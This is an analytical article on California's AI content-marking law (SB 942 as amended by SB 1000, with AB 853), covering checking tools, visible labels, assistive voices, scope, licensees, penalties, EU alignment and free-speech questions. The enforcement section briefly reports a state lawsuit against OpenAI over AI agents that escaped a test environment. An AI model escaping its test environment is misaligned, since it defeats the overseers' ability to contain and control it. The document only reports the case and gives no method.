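Kyle quotes the Assembly Judiciary Committee's illustration, which replaced the phone call with a video of Biden circulating on social media. In that example, a viewer could upload the video, and the tool would show the provider, the AI system used and the creation date. Kyle replied that the viewer would not know which provider's tool to use, and asked how many sites a person might have to visit: "Is it 5? 15? Maybe 50?" He mentioned at least 1,500 generative AI start-ups, but that figure counts young companies with room to grow, and far fewer would have had a million monthly users. He also objected that providers would have only four months to build the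 tool. The Legislature addressed this in August by setting a start date of January 2026.

SB 1000 makes the search problem harder by ending the user threshold, since more systems could have made any given file. But it also makes the search easier. Providers may now send users to a shared third-party tool, and their marks must comply or work with recognised standards, so one tool should be able to read many providers' marks.

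Kyle also warned that errors would mislead people. A tool that reads its own provider's marks is more likely to miss AI-generated content than to raise a false alarm. A false alarm requires a chance match or a forgery, whereas the tool finds nothing whenever someone has stripped the mark or used another company's generator. Users may wrongly conclude that content is real because the tool found nothing.

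Nobody in this dispute produced error rates for the kind of tool the Act requires. The two 2026 committee analyses of SB 1000 contain neither error rates nor figures on how many people use such tools. Both came out before August 2, 2026, when the duty to offer one began. The nearest evidence is WITNESS's finding that editing software often breaks provenance records. If that is common, tools that depend on those records will miss a good deal of AI content that nobody has tried to disguise.

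### The loss of the visible label

CITED supported the 2024 Act and most of SB 1000, but it objected when Becker removed the visible-label option. It told the California Legislature in April 2026 that a visible label was still the easiest way for consumers to see quickly where content came from. It conceded that misleading labels were a risk, but said the benefit was greater in "the vast majority of use cases". CITED also pointed out that Washington State's legislature had just adopted HB 1170, a bill modelled on California's Act that included the visible labels.

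Senate staff explained that Becker was responding to concerns that visible labels were easy to fake and could confuse people. ForensicVB LLC, which supported SB 1000, cited reports that offenders on the dark web were labelling real child sexual abuse images as AI-generated, expecting investigators to turn to other files first. Investigators therefore have good reason to distrust visible labels, but this is a weak argument for stopping AI companies from offering them, because an offender can type the words onto a picture without any company's help.

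The label's main weakness was that users could refuse it. Someone planning to deceive would do so, as Kyle had said in 2024, so the label would appear mostly on honest people's work. It still had some value there, because a labeled joke picture is less likely to mislead people after a stranger reposts it, and viewers can tell what it is without uploading it anywhere.

AB 853 will partly fill the gap from January 2027, when large platforms must start showing users a notice based on the hidden data. The notice will appear only if that data is still intact, and small websites and printed leaflets will not carry one.

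CITED also asked for a more precise list of the "minor modifications" that SB 1000 leaves out. Becker removed resampling from the list and specified that "resizing" and "format conversions" meant changes to files. The list still names types of edit without limiting their extent, so cropping a person out of a scene appears to count as minor. The final law includes the wider coverage CITED had praised and drops the undefined term "interactive experiences" from the entertainment exemption, as CITED had wanted.

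### AI voices as assistive technology

In a letter of June 9, 2026, Disability Rights California raised a problem that had not come up in the 2024 debate. Some people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), cerebral palsy and other conditions that affect speech use AI voices to speak their own words to service providers, in public discussion and in everyday conversation. The group warned that labelling this speech as AI-generated could misrepresent it as synthetic content and reveal that the speaker has a disability.

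Listeners can't hear a hidden mark, so the harm would come later, when other software reads it. For example, if a woman with ALS posts a video in which she speaks through an AI voice, a large platform could, under AB 853, tell viewers that AI had generated or substantially altered the content.

In June, Becker responded with a hidden mark that identifies assistive systems. The mark addresses the first concern, because anyone who reads it can see why the voice is synthetic. But it makes the second concern worse, because it comes close to revealing that the speaker is disabled.

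Assembly staff suggested delaying the requirement so that marking technology could adapt. The final law goes further and grants the exemption that Disability Rights California had asked for, but only until 2029. After that, the law will require the mark that could disclose a speaker's disability.

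## What lawyers said about scope and compliance

After SB 942 became law, law firms began publishing alerts telling companies whether it applied to them and what they would have to build. Firms publish these alerts partly to win clients, and Cooley's, from October 2024, ends with a notice that it may count as attorney advertising. Readers can check a firm's interpretation of the law against the statute, but not its opinion of how hard compliance will be.

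### Who the law covers

The signed Act covered systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users, and Cooley read that threshold as a worldwide count. A system had to be available in California, but its million users could live anywhere. The wording supports this reading, because "publicly accessible within the geographic boundaries of the state" describes the system, not its users.

Cooley also said the law does not cover systems that produce only text or code, including some widely used chatbots. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) said only that the requirements do not apply to AI-generated text. Morgan Lewis' reading is closer to the statute, which counts text generators as generative AI and requires every covered provider to offer a checking tool. Read literally, the statute would require the maker of a text-only chatbot to offer a tool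 for checking pictures its system can't make, though a court would probably not enforce such a pointless requirement. If a chatbot also generates pictures, the law applies to those pictures.

Cooley advised developers to track when their system would pass a million users, but SB 1000 removed that threshold on September 30, 2026. Morrison Foerster warned that businesses outside the old law might now have to comply immediately. Large companies had 22 months between the signing of SB 942 and the start of their duties, whereas a two-person start-up with 500 users became a covered provider the day SB 1000 became law. So did a hobbyist or university lab with an image generator open to the public, since the only remaining exemptions are for video games and, until 2029, assistive technology.

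SB 1000 spares small developers some work by letting them send users to another organisation's checking tool. That tool must be able to read the developer's marks, and users must be able to reach it through the developer's own interface. A developer who releases only a model file may have no interface for the link.

Whether the Act covers people who adapt someone else's model is less clear. It applies to anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a system. AB 2013, a California law on training data from the same legislative session, also applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" one. Cooley explained that this includes retraining or fine-tuning. Because SB 942 lacks those words, a court could infer that someone who only fine-tunes a model hasn't produced a new one. But Senate staff said the purpose of removing the threshold was to reach people who modify open-source systems,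 which supports the opposite reading.

### What a provider has to build

The Act requires the hidden mark to be extraordinarily difficult to remove and to work with recognised industry standards. These requirements can conflict, because WITNESS found that records in the dominant format break easily. A provider can argue that a more durable mark isn't technically feasible, but the Act doesn't define feasibility.

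The signed Act made the hidden (latent) mark compulsory, as Cooley and Morgan Lewis both recognised. Jones Day's *California Enacts AI Transparency Law Requiring Disclosures for AI Content* misread this duty by treating the hidden mark as an option for users, like the visible (manifest) label. It told providers to supply "some indication, manifest or latent". A company that followed this advice might have offered only a visible label.

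The free checking tool must have an API as well as a way to submit files and links, and Cooley found it unclear how users would get access to the API. Companies usually give access keys to people who register, but SB 1000 complicates this because a provider may not require personal information for access beyond what is "strictly necessary" to comply with the Act.

The same restriction applies to the AI system itself. Taken literally, it would stop a company from requiring an email address or a payment card to sign up for an image generator, since the company needs neither to mark a file. Morrison Foerster listed the restriction without discussing its scope. The Legislature may have meant to cover only information that companies collect for the purposes of the Act, but the clause doesn't include that limit.

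Providers must also limit the data they keep. Morrison Foerster described the 2026 restrictions as broader than the original ones, and they now cover using, selling and sharing personal information as well as collecting it. They are narrower in one respect, because SB 1000 drops the 2024 Act's separate limit on keeping submitted files. A provider can apparently keep an uploaded picture that contains no personal information.

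Cooley expected "significant development changes" to user interfaces and back-end systems, and Morgan Lewis predicted significant operational, technical and contractual effects. Neither firm estimated the hours or the cost. Becker also gave no figures when he argued that marking costs little compared with developing a model. His argument is more convincing for a company that trains a large model than for someone who spends almost nothing adapting a free one.

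### Licensees and openly released models

In August 2026, Morgan Lewis described the original licence rule, which still required a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled the marks. Cooley pointed out that the duty applied only when a provider knew of the change and did not require providers to investigate. SB 1000 keeps the knowledge requirement but replaces compulsory revocation with what Morrison Foerster called a "notice, remediation, and reporting process".

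If a provider learns at noon on a Monday that a design company has switched off the marks in a system it licenses from the provider, the provider has until noon on Thursday to end the company's authorisation or send a notice. If it sends the notice at that deadline, the design company has until noon the following Monday to restore the marks or stop using the system, and to report which it did. The system could therefore run unmarked for seven days, three more than under the old rule. If the company doesn't report back, or reports that it did neither, the provider must tell the Attorney General, but the law sets no deadline for doing so.

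Both versions of the Act fit poorly with openly released models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Under the 2024 Act it was hard to know whether the developer of such a model was covered, because monthly users are hard to count when the model runs on private machines. Revoking a user's licence would have made further use unlawful but left the file on the user's disk. Revocation also conflicted with open-source licences that GitHub and others regard as irrevocable.

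Assembly staff wrote in the California Legislature's June 2026 analysis that Becker had revised the licence terms to fit "common licensing practices", and that providers need to act only against an "identifiable" licensee. The final Act keeps that word but doesn't define it. If someone posts an altered model under a pseudonym, the developer may be able to message the account without knowing who owns it. Sending the notice seems safer, since the developer can then report a failure to reply and leave the Attorney General to find the owner. The licence rule doesn't apply to a person who leaves the model intact but strips the marks from finished pictures.

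AB 853's duty on hosting sites, which begins in January 2027, may affect open models more, because a site can stop offering new users a model that doesn't place the marks, even though the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. Small developers may therefore have to satisfy a hosting site before any prosecutor contacts them.

### Penalties

The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue under the Act, and a defendant who loses pays their legal fees. Morgan Lewis noted that members of the public can't. They might try to sue under another law. Cooley explained that California's Unfair Competition Law lets people sue if they lost money or property through a violation, though Cooley was discussing AB 2013, not SB 942. AB 2013 has no enforcement mechanism of its own.

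The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A provider that went 30 days without a checking tool, but otherwise complied, would owe $150,000. The Act sets a fixed amount, so a judge has no obvious room to reduce it, although Jones Day described the fine as "up to" $5,000 a day.

The text does not settle what happens when a provider commits several breaches at once. Cooley asked in 2024 whether two unmarked images made on the same day would be one violation or two, and SB 1000 rewrote the penalty section without answering. Suppose the provider in the example also failed to mark 1,000 images a day:

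| How a court counts | Penalty for 30 days |
|---|---|
| One violation per day | $150,000 |
| One per day for each duty breached (tool and marks) | $300,000 |
| One per unmarked image, plus the daily count for the tool | $150,150,000 |

The daily rule favours the first answer because it treats each day "in violation of this chapter" as one violation, however many duties the provider breached. A prosecutor could argue that the rule only extends the penalty for a continuing breach, and that separate failures still count as separate violations. Morgan Lewis called the enforcement mechanisms "aggressive". If courts count by the day, a full year of violations would cost $1,825,000, so that description fits small developers better than large companies.

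The $5,000 penalty may not build up daily for some violators. In the text CalMatters publishes, SB 1000 makes any "violator" liable for the penalty but counts each day as a separate violation only for covered providers, large platforms and makers of recording devices. That list omits hosting sites and licensees, though a licensee who is also a covered provider would still be penalized for each day.

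Falsely presenting a system as assistive technology carries a penalty ten times as large, $50,000 per violation, and each day again counts as a separate violation. This penalty and the assistive technology exemption, which gives companies a reason to make the false claim, both expire on January 1, 2029.

SB 1000 also blocks any suit filed before it took effect if the conduct would be lawful under the new rules. For instance, a city attorney who had sued in August 2026 over a missing visible-label option would have had to drop the case. The clause doesn't cover suits filed later over the same conduct.

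### Enforcement so far

No lawsuit, enforcement action or official guidance under the Act appears to have become public by early December 2026. SB 1000 requires the Attorney General to set up a way for providers to report licensees but sets no deadline.

The state has acted against AI companies on other grounds. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Department of Justice announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI over a cyberattack on Hugging Face and mentioned that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law and concerns AI agents that escaped a test environment. The suit shows that the state will take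 a leading developer to court, but it has no bearing on how a court would read the marking rules.

### The match with European rules

AB 853 moved the Act's start date to August 2, 2026 to align it with the European Union's AI Act, according to a post on LexBlog, a site for legal blogs. That August, Senator Josh Becker quoted European working-group chairs who called the two sets of marking rules aligned.

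The central duty is similar in SB 942 and Article 50 of the EU AI Act, since both require machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, video and audio. A company can use one marking system in both markets if the mark includes the facts California lists. But Article 50 also covers text. It exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the material, while California exempts a fixed list of techniques regardless of their effect. California also has the stricter rule on licensees, as GitHub's comparison with the European code of practice showed.

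### Free speech and federal law

American courts treat a law that makes a company publish information as a regulation of the company's speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out the three tests a court might apply. It doesn't discuss SB 942, but a challenge to the law would raise the same questions.

Strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest, and few laws survive it. Courts apply one of two easier tests to commercial speech, each named after a Supreme Court case. Under *Central Hudson*, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. *Zauderer*, which is easier still for the state to meet, allows compulsory disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and don't impose an undue burden.

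California's hidden mark seems to qualify as factual, since it contains a company name, a system version, a time and an identifier, but no opinion. It is less clear whether the mark is commercial speech. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013, which Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged, partly because the training-data summaries it requires help people compare products. A mark on a picture mostly informs people who aren't choosing an image generator, though the state could answer that the mark still describes the company's product.

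The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) presented the ruling as a clear win for California. Sokhansanj and Arnold were more cautious. Judge Bernal had applied *Central Hudson*, thought it too early to decide whether AB 2013 required too much, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Swift (2026) reported in July that no earlier constitutional challenge to a state's AI transparency rules had reached a federal appeals court.

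The same court ruled on California's climate-disclosure laws on November 9. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the court found two requirements likely unconstitutional, one for reports on climate risk and one for figures on "Scope 3" emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and customers. The court let the reporting of direct emissions go ahead. That outcome fits Sokhansanj and Arnold's suggestion that courts are more willing to accept plain facts about a company's own product than judgments on contested subjects. The hidden mark conveys facts of that kind, so it would probably be safer from legal challenge.

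Visible labels carry more legal risk than hidden marks. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, describes a ruling that struck down a different California law, which regulated AI content about elections. That law exempted satire only if it carried a disclaimer, and the court thought a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". A hidden mark would not have that effect, and the 2024 Act let users refuse the visible label. AB 853's platform notices may carry more risk, because from January 2027 they will show viewers that AI made a picture whether or not its creator wants them to know.

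The other threat to the Act is federal action. The law firm Pillsbury noted that President Trump's 2025 executive orders had begun a phased federal approach to AI. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) described AI executives meeting Trump to endorse industry self-regulation while Newsom was deciding which AI bills to sign. An executive order can't repeal a state law. To block the Act, Congress would have to override it, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.
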